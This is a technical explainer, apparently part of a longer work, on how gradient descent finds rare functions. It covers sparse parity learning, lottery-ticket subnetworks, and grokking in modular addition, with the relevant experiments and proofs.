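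In a large network, some neurons may start in a much better position than others. Edelman and colleagues studied this with a sparse initialization, in which each neuron starts with a weight of 1 on $s$ randomly chosen inputs and 0 on the rest. A neuron is lucky if its $s$ inputs include all $k$ relevant ones. To find the relevant inputs, a lucky neuron only has to separate them from its other $s-k$ inputs, so it needs about $s^{k-1}$ examples instead of $n^{k-1}$.

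With 51 inputs, four of them relevant, and $s=11$, about one neuron in 757 is lucky. By the same calculation, a lucky neuron's signal equals the accumulated error after about 2,700 examples, compared with 380,000 for a neuron connected to all 51 inputs. A network of 3,000 neurons with $s=11$ contains about four lucky ones on average, and at least one in about 98% of random starts. The paper's theorem for the whole network requires more data than this one-neuron estimate, but the trade-off is the same, and a smaller $s$ requires more neurons and fewer examples.

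At the start, the lucky neurons have a stronger gradient signal than the others, but they don't compute the parity. They are rare among neurons, yet nearly every wide, randomly initialized network contains some. Edelman and colleagues compare them to winning lottery tickets, a term from research on small subnetworks that train unusually well.

They tested the idea in about 200,000 training runs, with networks of 10 to 100,000 neurons and training sets of 100 to a million examples. Wider networks succeeded more often, with less data and in fewer steps. This was also true with ordinary dense starting weights, for which the theorems don't hold. More data sometimes reduced the success rate, but only in the narrower networks. In Peleg and Hein's experiments on images, width made almost no difference to Guess and Check, as one would expect if the main benefit of width is to give gradient descent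 more starting points.

*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) describes the same trade-off in terms of how precise the gradients have to be. A neuron connected to fewer inputs has a stronger signal, so its gradients can be rougher, but the network needs more neurons to include the right combinations. At the extreme, most of the search would move from training into the initialization. A network could start with a neuron for every possible product of $k-1$ inputs, and a single rough gradient would then be enough to identify the parity. For 51 inputs and $k=4$, that would take 20,825 neurons, one for each set of three inputs.

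### Learning rates and repeated data

Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Faster Training*, found that sampling error can help training, though theories of learning with fresh examples tend to treat it as an obstacle. They used full-batch gradient descent to train a two-layer network on the parity of six out of 20 input bits. Training took more than 2,000 steps on all 1,048,576 possible inputs, where the gradient has no sampling error, and 1,500 steps on a random subset of 16,384. Each step on the subset also took much less computation, so training on it needed about 100 times less computation in total.

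Their explanation is that each layer affects how fast the other learns. The gradient on the first layer, which has to find the relevant inputs, is proportional to the weights in the second. In a small dataset, inputs and labels have accidental correlations of order $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of examples. For 16,384 examples this is about 0.008, well above the true signal of order 0.0006. These accidental correlations make the second layer's weights grow, which speeds up learning in the first.

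Two tests support this. A small dataset with random labels gave a comparable speed-up, so the benefit can't come from information about the right answer. When Liu and colleagues adjusted the starting weights or learning rates of individual layers, most of the difference between small and large datasets disappeared. In principle, the network could use the exact gradient directly, but the learning rate would have to be of order $n^k$, or 64 million in this case, which is impractical.

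For other targets, repeating data can reveal a signal that a single pass misses. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2025) studies labels that depend on normally distributed inputs only through one hidden direction. In $n$ dimensions, a random starting direction has an alignment of about $1/\sqrt n$ with the hidden one. Under ordinary SGD, the alignment $\alpha$ at first grows at a rate proportional to $\alpha^{p-1}$. Here $p$ is the target's information exponent, the lowest degree with a nonzero coefficient when the target is written as a sum of standard uncorrelated polynomials.

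For example, if $z$ is the input's position along the hidden direction and the label is $z^3-3z$, the label has no correlation with $z$ or $z^2$, so $p=3$. With $n=1{,}000$ inputs, $\alpha$ starts near 0.03 and its growth rate is proportional to $\alpha^2$, which is about 0.001. SGD needs on the order of $n^2$ examples, or a million. But the square of the label does correlate with $z^2$, so squaring the labels before training lowers the exponent to 2 and the number of examples needed to roughly $n$, apart from logarithmic factors. The generative exponent is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can achieve.

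The labels don't have to be transformed by hand if SGD takes two steps on the same example. The first step changes the weights by an amount that depends on the label, and the second multiplies that change by the label again, so the combined update contains the squared label. Tsiolis and colleagues get the same effect by updating the second layer and then the first on each example. The learning rate of the initial step has to be large enough for the squared term to matter. For the cubic example, a second-layer rate below about $1/\sqrt n$ gives no improvement. In simulations with 50 inputs, the number of examples needed stayed constant as the rate increased to a threshold, then fell. Two training runs with the same network, starting weights and data could therefore learn very different things if one uses larger steps.

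This method doesn't help with parity. Its labels are always 1 or $-1$, so their squares are always 1, and no other transformation of a two-valued label adds information either. But the order of the data can help. In *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (2026), SGD learned a parity of five inputs out of 50 from examples generated by a random walk, in which each example is related to the one before. Unlike independent examples, successive examples from a walk can show which inputs are relevant, because if only one input changes and the label changes too, the parity must depend on that input.

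Gradient descent can therefore reach a rare function in practical time if the gradients along the way carry a signal towards it strong enough to accumulate above the noise. Whether they do depends on the target's intermediate terms, the network's width and starting weights, the data and the learning rate. The function's probability among random networks and the number of alternatives do not determine how hard it is to reach.

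## Lottery tickets: what useful subnetworks exist before training

In the parity experiments of Edelman and colleagues, wide networks usually contained a few lucky neurons that started out connected to all the right inputs. Ordinary networks may also contain useful subnetworks by chance. A subnetwork is what remains after some of a network's weights are deleted. A network with $N$ weights has $2^N$ subnetworks, so a few may be useful before training even if almost all are not.

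The weak form of the lottery ticket hypothesis is that some subnetworks, trained alone from their original random weights, can do as well as the whole network. The strong form is that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that performs well without any training. Either could be true even if ordinary training never singles out such a subnetwork.

### Train, prune, reset and retrain

Engineers often prune trained networks, deleting most of the weights with little loss of accuracy. The resulting small networks are usually hard to train from new random weights, but Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found that they can train well from their old ones. The procedure has four steps:

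1. Draw random starting weights $\theta_0$ and save a copy.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete the weights that ended up closest to zero. A mask $m$ records the result, with a 1 for each surviving weight and a 0 for each deleted one.
4. Reset the survivors to their values in $\theta_0$ and train the subnetwork alone.

Frankle and Carbin found the smallest subnetworks by repeating this cycle. They typically deleted 20% of the surviving weights each round, which left about 3.5% after 15 rounds. A winning ticket is a subnetwork that matches the full network's test accuracy without needing more training steps.

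Their main test used a fully connected network with 266,000 weights on MNIST. Tickets with 21% of the weights reached their lowest loss on held-out images 38% sooner than the full network. Tickets with 13.5% of the weights were the most accurate, slightly more so than the full network. At 3.6% of the weights, or about 9,600, accuracy fell back to the full network's level.

A control experiment kept each mask but drew new random values for the surviving weights. These redrawn networks became less accurate than the full network when 21% of the weights remained, whereas the tickets did so only at 2.9%. At 21%, the redrawn networks took 2.5 times as long to train as the tickets and were half a percentage point less accurate.

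The mask alone therefore can't explain a ticket's success, but the control doesn't show that the starting weights were exceptional. The mask comes from a training run that began at $\theta_0$, so it keeps weights that suited that run, and redrawing them breaks the match between mask and weights.

Starting weights also matter less when pruning is moderate. Zhuang Liu and colleagues found that VGG-19, an image network with 20 million weights, trained just as well from new starting weights after losing up to 80% of its connections. Frankle and Carbin confirmed this, but found that the original weights mattered when they pruned further.

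The surviving weights in a winning ticket moved further during training than the others did, so the ticket was not a nearly finished network at initialization. Its advantage probably lies in how well gradient descent can improve it, as with the lucky neurons. Frankle and Carbin conjectured, but did not test, that SGD finds and trains a well-initialized subnetwork whenever it trains a full network. On this view, large networks are easier to train because they contain more candidate subnetworks.

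### Subnetworks that work without training

The first evidence for the strong form came from applying masks to untrained networks. A random network classifies about 10% of MNIST digits correctly, which is chance level. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) deleted the weights that had ended up small in a training run and left the rest at their random starting values, which raised accuracy to nearly 40%. Also deleting the weights that had changed sign during training raised it to 80%. When they then gave all the surviving weights in a layer the same size, keeping only their signs, accuracy reached 86% on MNIST and 41% on CIFAR-10.

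Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, searched for masks directly with an algorithm called edge-popup. It gives every weight a score, and the network uses only the highest-scoring weights in each layer. SGD raises a weight's score when including that weight would tend to lower the loss, but never changes the weight itself.

On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, the best subnetwork found kept 30% of the random weights in a Wide ResNet-50 network and classified 73.3% of images correctly. This equals the accuracy of ResNet-34, a trained network of about the same size as the subnetwork. Training all of Wide ResNet-50's weights gives 78.1%. On CIFAR-10, a wide enough random network contained a subnetwork as accurate as the fully trained network.

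Wider networks gave better subnetworks even when the number of surviving weights stayed the same. Masks that kept 30% to 70% of the weights generally worked best, and the number of possible subsets is largest when half are kept. Both results suggest that the quality of the subnetwork depends on how many subsets there are to choose from.

A search can also find useful networks among random weights without deleting connections. In *Slot Machines* (2021), each connection has several fixed random values, and the search picks one of them. A fully connected network reached 97.0% accuracy on MNIST with two options per connection and 98.2% with eight.

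### Counting the subsets

A single target weight shows why good subnetworks should exist. Suppose we want to multiply an input by 0.3, and a random network has 20 parallel connections with weights drawn uniformly between $-1$ and 1. Deleting some of the connections leaves a network that multiplies the input by the sum of the remaining weights.

Twenty weights have $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ subsets. The sum of a randomly chosen subset has a mean of zero and a variance of $20/6$, and roughly follows a bell curve. The number of sums per unit of length near zero is therefore about

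$$\frac{2^{20}}{\sqrt{2\pi\cdot 20/6}}\approx 229{,}000,$$

so neighbouring sums are on average about 4 millionths apart. A randomly chosen subset has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of coming within 0.0001 of 0.3. But with a million subsets, about 45 of them should come that close, so it is nearly certain that at least one does.

If we could keep only one of the 20 weights, the best one would typically miss the target by about 0.05. To match the precision we get from subsets of the 20, we would have to pick that one weight from about 460,000. With subsets, each extra weight nearly halves the spacing between the possible sums, so the number of weights needed grows only logarithmically with the required precision.

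Ramanujan and colleagues apply the same reasoning to whole networks. If each of $S$ subnetworks has a probability $q$ of performing well, the chance that none does is roughly

$$(1-q)^S\approx e^{-qS}.$$

A thousand weights have about $10^{301}$ subsets, so the chance of failure is negligible even if $q$ is $10^{-100}$. This is only a heuristic, because it treats the subnetworks as independent although they share weights.

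Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020) gave the first proof of the strong form, for fully connected ReLU networks, in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. Their construction uses individual random weights that are close to the target's, so the random network must be very wide. The width needed to approximate a target of width $d$ and depth $l$ with error $\epsilon$ grows roughly as $d^5l^2/\epsilon^2$.

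*Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (Pensia, Nagle and colleagues, 2020) uses sums of weights instead. It proves that a random network twice as deep as the target only has to be wider by a factor of about $\log(dl/\epsilon)$. The proof relies on George Lueker's theorem that the subset sums leave no large gaps even though they are not independent.

This result extends to the attention layers of transformers. These layers multiply a "query" matrix by a "key" matrix to decide which parts of a text to combine. Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025), in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, treat that product as a two-layer network, so pruning two random matrices can reproduce the product of two trained ones. Their proof for whole transformers leaves out the normalization layers that real ones use. In a synthetic test, the approximation error fell as $0.8e^{-0.06n}$,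 where $n$ is the number of hidden dimensions, so about every 38 extra dimensions cut it tenfold. They also ran edge-popup on GPT-2 models and found better untrained subnetworks after enlarging the random query and key weights by a factor of about 2.8, as their theory suggested.

All these proofs depend on deleting individual weights. Malach and colleagues showed that in a network with one hidden layer, deleting whole neurons is only about as powerful as training the last layer on top of random features. Even copying a single ReLU neuron this way can take exponentially many neurons or exponentially large weights.

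### What existence leaves open

The theorem of Pensia and colleagues covers every target network of a given size at once. A random network wide enough to contain a good digit classifier therefore also contains one that classifies every 3 as an 8, and others that fit the training digits but fail on new ones. Training produces very few of these functions, so the existence of a matching subnetwork doesn't determine which one training produces. For the same reason, the probable existence of a deceptive subnetwork at initialization doesn't show that training could find it.

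These subnetworks differ in their masks, and Pensia and colleagues use this to prove that the logarithmic factor is close to the minimum for networks of fixed depth. A random network with $N$ weights has at most $2^N$ masks, and it needs enough of them to approximate every target. Specifying one weight between $-1$ and 1 to within 0.01 means distinguishing about 100 values, which takes at least $\log_2 100\approx 6.6$ yes-or-no choices. Specifying an arbitrary network with 397,000 weights would take about 2.6 million such choices. The random weights contain no information about the task, so everything task-specific in an untrained subnetwork must come from the search for its mask.

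That search can be as demanding as training. Pensia and colleagues rebuilt a trained MNIST network using about 21 random numbers for each of its 397,000 weights. The copy kept the original's accuracy of 97.19%, but choosing which numbers to keep took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores. The search also needed the trained weights as targets. Edge-popup doesn't need a trained network, but it runs SGD for 100 passes through labelled images. Finding the best mask is also NP-hard, so no known method always does it quickly.

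Ordinary training changes every weight rather than deleting some. To expose an untrained subnetwork that already works, SGD would have to cancel or shrink everything else while leaving that subnetwork's weights almost unchanged. In Frankle and Carbin's experiments, the weights that survived pruning had changed the most, which suggests that SGD was not doing this.

### Larger networks need some training first

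The original ticket experiment often fails on larger networks. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) compared heavily pruned tickets with two controls. One control kept the mask and redrew the weights, and the other deleted weights at random. The first four numeric columns in this table are test accuracies in percent.

| Network | Full network | Ticket reset to step 0 | Same mask, new weights | Random mask | Training needed for stability |
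|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 98.3 | 98.2 | 97.5 | 96.7 | none |
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | 91.7 | 88.5 | 88.8 | 88.6 | 0.8% |
| VGG-16 (CIFAR-10) | 93.7 | 90.9 | 91.0 | 89.4 | 1.6% |
| Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | 78.1 | 75.7 | 75.5 | 75.2 | 3.5% |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 76.1 | 73.7 | 73.4 | 73.1 | 5.5% |

For all the networks except LeNet, the original starting weights gave little or no advantage over new ones. Frankle and colleagues solved this by rewinding, or resetting the surviving weights to their values from an early point in training instead of to initialization. Subnetworks rewound to about the points in the last column matched the full networks. Frankle and colleagues call these "matching" subnetworks instead of winning tickets because they no longer start from random weights.

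The last column shows when the subnetwork becomes stable. To test stability, Frankle and colleagues trained two copies from the same weights with different batch orders and other random variation, then measured the error along the straight line between the two sets of trained weights. If the error rose by less than two percentage points, both copies were in the same low-loss region, and the subnetwork counted as stable. Heavily pruned subnetworks matched the full network's accuracy only when they were stable.

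In the larger networks, then, the starting weights don't determine which low-loss region a run will reach. The first few percent of training does much to determine this, and it also changes the weights so that a small subnetwork can train successfully from them. This is evidence that early training creates these tickets, rather than SGD merely finding them in the random weights.

This evidence is limited because it comes from one method of choosing masks, which can miss a trainable subnetwork that exists at step 0. Theorems on untrained subnetworks show that wide enough random networks contain subnetworks that perform well without training. The results also depend on the training recipe. When the learning rate rose gradually, ResNet-20 had subnetworks that matched the full network from step 0, with 89.6% accuracy compared with 89.7%. But the standard recipe reached a higher accuracy of 91.7%.

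Newer studies of internal features also give mixed evidence. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, studied small networks that learn logical clauses, where they could measure how far each feature was from its final form. The winning tickets corresponded to features that were already close to that form at initialization. By contrast, *Feature Lottery?* (2026) reports almost no early signal in a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits another network's activity into separate features. At step 46 of 20,000, the features' measured quality had a correlation of only 0.03 with their final quality. By step 1,000, researchers could predict which features would do well.

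### Signs matter more than sizes

Zhou and colleagues tested which properties of a ticket's starting weights matter. They drew new values, shuffled the old ones within a layer, or gave every surviving weight in a layer the same size. All three changes hurt training when the signs were random. When each weight kept its original sign, the tickets trained much better under all three changes, and those with equal-sized weights trained about as well as those with the original weights.

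Good starting points therefore include a wide range of sizes for every weight. But if every sign had to be right, drawing new random values for a ticket with 9,600 weights and the same mask would succeed only once in about $10^{2,890}$ draws. Yet in small networks almost every training run yields a ticket, probably because pruning picks the mask after the random draw and can keep weights whose signs already suit the task.

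Pruning also has some of the effect of training, so a ticket reset to step 0 still contains some of the results of training. Zhou and colleagues found that tickets usually did better when the pruned weights were fixed at zero than at their starting values. Pruning tends to remove weights already moving toward zero, so setting them to zero completes a change that training had begun. When the researchers zeroed only the pruned weights that had moved toward zero and froze the others at their starting values, the networks did at least as well as when all the pruned weights were zeroed.

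In larger networks, early training seems to set the signs of the weights. *Sign-In to the Lottery* (2025) follows a ResNet-50 on ImageNet as three methods gradually remove 90% of its weights. The signs changed early and then stayed mostly fixed. A sparse network with the learned mask and learned signs could train well, but one with the learned mask, learned sizes and random signs did barely better than a network trained from scratch. This may partly explain why rewinding helps, since weights from slightly later in training would have more of the right signs.

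### Moving a mask to another network

A mask from one network usually works poorly on another random initialization. This may be partly because two networks can learn similar features in different positions, since swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the network's function. A mask made for one network would then delete the wrong connections in the other.

Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, tested this by training two full networks, A and B, and pairing neurons that responded similarly to the same images. They rearranged A's mask to fit B's neurons, then used it to train B from an early point in B's training. With 90% of the weights removed from a ResNet-20, B's average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 88.68% with A's original mask and 89.38% with the rearranged one. A's own ticket reached 91.15%, so rearranging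 closed a little over a quarter of the gap.

The rearranged mask came closer to the original ticket's accuracy in wider networks, where the neurons are easier to pair. The pairing is only approximate, so a better method might close more of the gap. But neither the rearranged mask nor A's own ticket worked well without rewinding. The method also requires training B in full to find the pairing, so the rearranged mask contains information from B's training as well as A's.

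Adnan and colleagues also retrained the same ticket several times and found that pairs of the resulting networks disagreed on 3.5% of test images, compared with 9.3% for networks trained and pruned independently. Earlier work by Utku Evci's group had found that a ticket largely relearns the solution from which its mask came. A successful ticket is therefore partly a compressed record of an earlier training run, and its success is weak evidence of how often training would reach that solution from a new random start.

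## Grokking: a generalizing circuit replaces memorization

Training can replace a network's solution long after the network fits its training data perfectly. Alethea Power's group reported this in 2022, in small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks, and called it grokking. Training accuracy reaches 100% early, while accuracy on held-out examples stays low and then rises sharply many steps later.

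The memorizing and generalizing solutions both fit the training data, so the data can't change their relative odds. This makes grokking a good test of whether a generalizing solution wins because it has more volume or because the optimiser is biased towards it.

The standard example is modular addition, where the network adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained one-layer transformers on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested them on the rest. They used AdamW with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. About $10^{18,350}$ functions fit the training pairs, one for each possible set of answers to the other pairs, and only one is correct on every pair. With each of five random seeds, the network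 fitted the training pairs quickly but approached 100% test accuracy only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

### Adding numbers as angles

Nanda and colleagues worked out how one trained network does the addition. It turns each number into an angle, and adding angles wraps around a circle just as modular addition wraps around at 113. The circuit works in four steps:

1. Convert $a$ and $b$ into sines and cosines of the angles $w_ka$ and $w_kb$, where $w_k=2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number called the frequency.
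2. Combine them with the identity $\cos(w_k(a+b))=\cos(w_ka)\cos(w_kb)-\sin(w_ka)\sin(w_kb)$ and the matching one for sines.
3. For each possible answer $c$, compute $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which equals 1 if $c$ is correct and is smaller otherwise.
4. Add these values over several frequencies to get a score for $c$.

A single frequency separates the answers poorly, because the correct answer scores 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answer scores 0.998. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weight on each, the correct answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer only about 2.6.

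To check that the network relies on this circuit, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of its computation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss significantly, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. When they removed the ten directions in the hidden layer that carry the five sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

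### Gradual growth before the jump

Knowing the circuit let Nanda and colleagues track its growth during training with two progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies are kept in the output, so it falls as the circuit becomes able to solve the task alone. Excluded loss is the training loss when only those frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit.

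| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | starts to fall | rises | high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

The circuit forms during the second phase, when training and test loss barely change. Test loss drops only in the third phase, as weight decay removes the memorizing components. As with sparse parities, the network can make steady progress towards a rare function while the loss stays flat.

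These measures depend on frequencies found in the fully trained network, so they can describe the circuit's growth only in retrospect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that this is typical of progress measures, and Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that theirs can't predict when the jump will happen.

Newer measurements also show that the circuit takes most of training to form. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), five transformers learned addition modulo 97. They had memorized the training pairs by about step 200. The wave structure formed between then and the jump in test accuracy, which came at step 14,260 on average.

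Some internal changes come later. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) tracks the effective rank of a weight matrix, roughly the number of independent patterns it uses. In 29 transformers that grokked, the main late fall in rank began when test accuracy already averaged 34%. In simpler networks, rank fell by 10.5% when they grokked but by only 1.1% when they trained on random labels. Low rank therefore accompanies generalization in these networks, but it is of little use for predicting it in advance.

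### What the random weights already contain

Random networks already contain the ingredients of the finished circuit, though the circuit itself is extremely unusual among them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies addition modulo 23 in a two-layer network with 512 neurons. Any list of 23 weights is the sum of a constant and waves of 11 frequencies. A random neuron contains all 11 frequencies, but after training each neuron has essentially one.

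He et al. proved, for a simplified network with small starting weights, that the frequencies within a neuron grow separately. The one that comes to dominate tends to start out relatively large, with its waves in the neuron's input and output weights already well aligned. It grows exponentially faster than the others. This resembles the magnification of components in linear networks, except that here the random starting weights determine which frequency dominates.

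A rough calculation indicates how rare the final pattern is at initialization. Suppose a neuron counts as finished when a single frequency accounts for at least 90% of the squared size of its input weights and of its output weights, ignoring the constants. If the starting weights are normally distributed, the probability of this is

$$11\times(0.1^{10})^2\approx1.1\times10^{-19}.$$

About one random network in $10^{9,700}$ would have all 512 neurons already in their finished pattern. The correct function must be at least somewhat more common, because other weights can compute it too. But in every random neuron, some frequency starts ahead of the rest, so training doesn't depend on the finished pattern appearing by chance.

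The same work suggests that memorization and the generalizing circuit are less separate than the three phases imply. When He and colleagues trained on 75% of the pairs, all the frequencies grew during memorization. This produced a noisy version of the wave solution that fitted only the training pairs and their mirror images, such as $(b,a)$ for $(a,b)$. Weight decay then removed the weaker frequencies from each neuron while the leading one kept growing.

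### Circuit efficiency

Weight decay can explain why the network doesn't simply keep its memorized answers. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, write the total loss as

$$L=L_{data}+\frac{\alpha}{2}P^2,$$

where $P^2$ is the sum of the squared weights and $\alpha$ sets the strength of weight decay. Even after the network answers every training example correctly, raising the scores of the correct answers still lowers $L_{data}$, but this usually requires larger weights, which the second term penalizes.

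One circuit is more efficient than another if it produces the same scores with a smaller $P$. Varma and colleagues argue that grokking happens when the generalizing circuit is more efficient than the memorizing one but slower to learn. The network then memorizes first, and gradient descent later lowers the total loss by strengthening the generalizing circuit and weakening the memorizing one.

Either condition could be removed in a toy simulation with two hard-coded circuits. When both circuits learned at the same speed, test loss fell along with training loss. When the generalizing circuit was less efficient than the memorizing one, test loss never fell.

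The argument also implies a critical amount of training data. Take a memorizing and a generalizing circuit that produce equally strong scores on the same $D$ training examples. They have the same $L_{data}$, so their total losses differ by

$$L_{mem}-L_{gen}=\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(P_{mem}(D)^2-P_{gen}^2\right).$$

The generalizing circuit already answers any new example correctly, so $P_{gen}$ doesn't depend on $D$. A memorizing circuit gets most new examples wrong and has to change to fit them, so $P_{mem}$ grows with $D$. The critical dataset size $D_{crit}$ is the point where the two are equal:

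$$P_{mem}(D_{crit})=P_{gen}.$$

If each memorized example added a fixed amount $c$ to the sum of squared weights, then $D_{crit}$ would be $P_{gen}^2/c$. On smaller datasets, memorizing would need a smaller sum of squared weights than generalizing. Since $\alpha$ multiplies both sums, stronger weight decay may speed up the switch but should not change $D_{crit}$.

This preference is partly built into the starting distribution too. If the starting weights come from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, their probability density is proportional to $e^{-P^2/2\sigma^2}$, so smaller weights have higher density. But efficiency compares individual weight settings, and a function's posterior probability also depends on how many settings compute it, so an efficient circuit could still be relatively rare.

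### Returning to memorization

Varma and colleagues first tested the claim about efficiency by training separate networks for each kind of circuit. They trained some on random labels, which forced them to memorize, and others on large datasets, which made them rely almost entirely on the wave circuit. With more data, the memorizing networks needed larger weights to produce the same scores, while the generalizing ones did not. Efficiency varied a lot between random seeds, and some memorizing circuits were more efficient than some generalizing ones.

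Varma and colleagues also predicted that grokking should be reversible. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs, then continued training on a small subset. Below a certain subset size, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero, even though the network already answered every remaining example correctly. They call this ungrokking, and it also happened on many other arithmetic and algebraic tasks. The threshold was almost the same for different strengths of weight decay, as they had predicted.

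Near the critical size, a network might end up with a mixture of both circuits. In 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training pairs, at least six clearly ended at intermediate test accuracy. Other runs only paused there. One with 1,532 pairs stayed at about 55% for 10 million epochs and then rose to 100%, perhaps because gradient descent reached a more efficient version of the circuit.

These experiments also showed that a single critical dataset size is too simple a description. One network trained from random weights ended at about 70% test accuracy with roughly 2,000 pairs, while networks that had already grokked kept that accuracy with 800 to 1,000. On small datasets, networks that started with the generalizing circuit also reached a lower training loss than those that started from random weights. So training from random weights can fail to reach a better solution that exists, and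 efficiency alone doesn't determine the optimiser probability.

### Other explanations for the delay

The efficiency account depends on weight decay, but Power's group and others have observed grokking without it, though it took longer. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularization. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent has other biases that favour the generalizing circuit, such as its tendency to increase margins.

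Tanishq Kumar's group explains grokking as a move from lazy training, which is enough to fit the training data, to slower feature learning. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the group found weight decay isn't always necessary and some generalizing solutions have larger weights than memorizing ones. These findings are evidence that the total size of the weights isn't the sole cause of grokking. But slow feature learning alone doesn't explain why a network that has already learned good features would return to memorization when the dataset shrinks.

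The two accounts can be combined, with efficiency determining where training ends and feature learning determining how long it takes. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, by Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, derives a related split into two phases for very weak weight decay. Training first reaches a set of solutions almost as if there were no weight decay, then drifts along it towards smaller weights. The drift begins after a time proportional to $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay, so halving $\lambda$ should roughly double the delay.

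Once a network fits its data, the remaining gradients are small, and rounding can make some of them zero. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about $6\times10^{-8}$ to 1 gives exactly 1. If the correct answer's score is at least 22 higher than each of the other 112 scores, the computer rounds its probability to 1, and the gradient that would raise that score further becomes zero. Weight decay helps prevent this by limiting the scores. Without it, rounding could delay or stop grokking, even if a better solution exists nearby.

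### Do generalizing solutions have more volume?

None of these accounts establishes whether generalizing solutions are rarer than memorizing ones. If they have less total volume, training has selected the rarer structure. If they have more, grokking slowly reaches the kind of solution that random sampling would usually have found, and the optimiser produces the early memorizing solution more often than such sampling would.

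Zhang and colleagues measured this with the molecular-dynamics method that Yang's group had used on other networks. They used a one-layer transformer like Nanda's and a modulus of 67, with half of the 4,489 possible pairs as training data. They studied three tasks of increasing difficulty: $x+y$, $x^2+y$ and $x^3+xy^2+y$. The sampling took 160 million epochs in total, at about 100 GPU-hours per million.

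For the first two tasks, most of the low-loss volume had high test accuracy. AdamW-trained networks with the same training loss generalized far worse for much of training, then moved into this larger, high-accuracy region. On the third task, which AdamW never learned, networks in the largest region didn't generalize either. Some networks reached about 20% test accuracy, compared with 1.5% for guessing, but they were atypical.

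The first two results support the slow-arrival reading and imply a huge bias towards the correct function. About $10^{4,100}$ functions fit half of the pairs. If one of them has most of their combined volume, it has roughly $10^{4,100}$ times the average. The correct function would then be rare in absolute terms but common relative to the other functions that fit, like the frequent functions in Mingard and colleagues' digit experiments.

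Zhang and colleagues also found no entropy barrier between memorization and generalization, meaning no range of intermediate test accuracies with much less volume than the memorizing region. Volume didn't drop along the way, and the training loss kept falling. They compare grokking to glass, which forms when a liquid cools too quickly for its molecules to settle into a stable arrangement. Similarly, gradient descent lowers the loss quickly, then moves slowly because the gradients have become small.

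WanD, an optimiser built to test this, adds random motion and pushes the network away from training losses it has already explored. With WanD, the network learned modular addition in about 2,000 steps, roughly as many as with AdamW, but without a long period of memorization. The size of its weights, $P$, rose to about 175, whereas fixing $P$ at 30 prevents grokking under AdamW. Generalization therefore doesn't require small weights. This doesn't refute the efficiency account, which concerns the size of the weights relative to the scores they produce.

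Zhang and colleagues measured volume by counting every setting of the weights equally within fixed bounds, chosen to cover the values that weights normally reach in training. The initialization distribution gives much more probability to small weights, so their result doesn't estimate the Bayesian posterior. Guess and Check with weights drawn from that distribution might favour different solutions.

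### Volume around a single solution

Fan and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they measured the low-loss region around one network at a time. They trained a simple network on addition modulo 97. Between epochs 500 and 5,000, test accuracy rose dramatically while training loss hardly changed, and the region around the network shrank steadily. By this measure, training moved the network from a large memorizing region to a small generalizing one.

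The two results are compatible if generalizing solutions are more numerous. Pakman and colleagues likewise distinguish the total volume of networks that generalize well from the size of individual low-loss regions. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small regions could together have a large volume.

The obvious ways to multiply solutions probably aren't enough, though. Reordering the neurons produces equivalent copies of memorizing networks too. Choosing five of the 56 frequencies available with a modulus of 113 gives about 3.8 million combinations, but in a network with 100,000 weights, making a region 0.02% wider in every direction increases its volume by a larger factor. Straight-line measurements also miss the curved parts of a region, which may matter more. The two experiments used different architectures, so their results might not conflict.

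*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) uses the local learning coefficient instead and associates generalization with the more degenerate solution. This association supports the slow-arrival reading.

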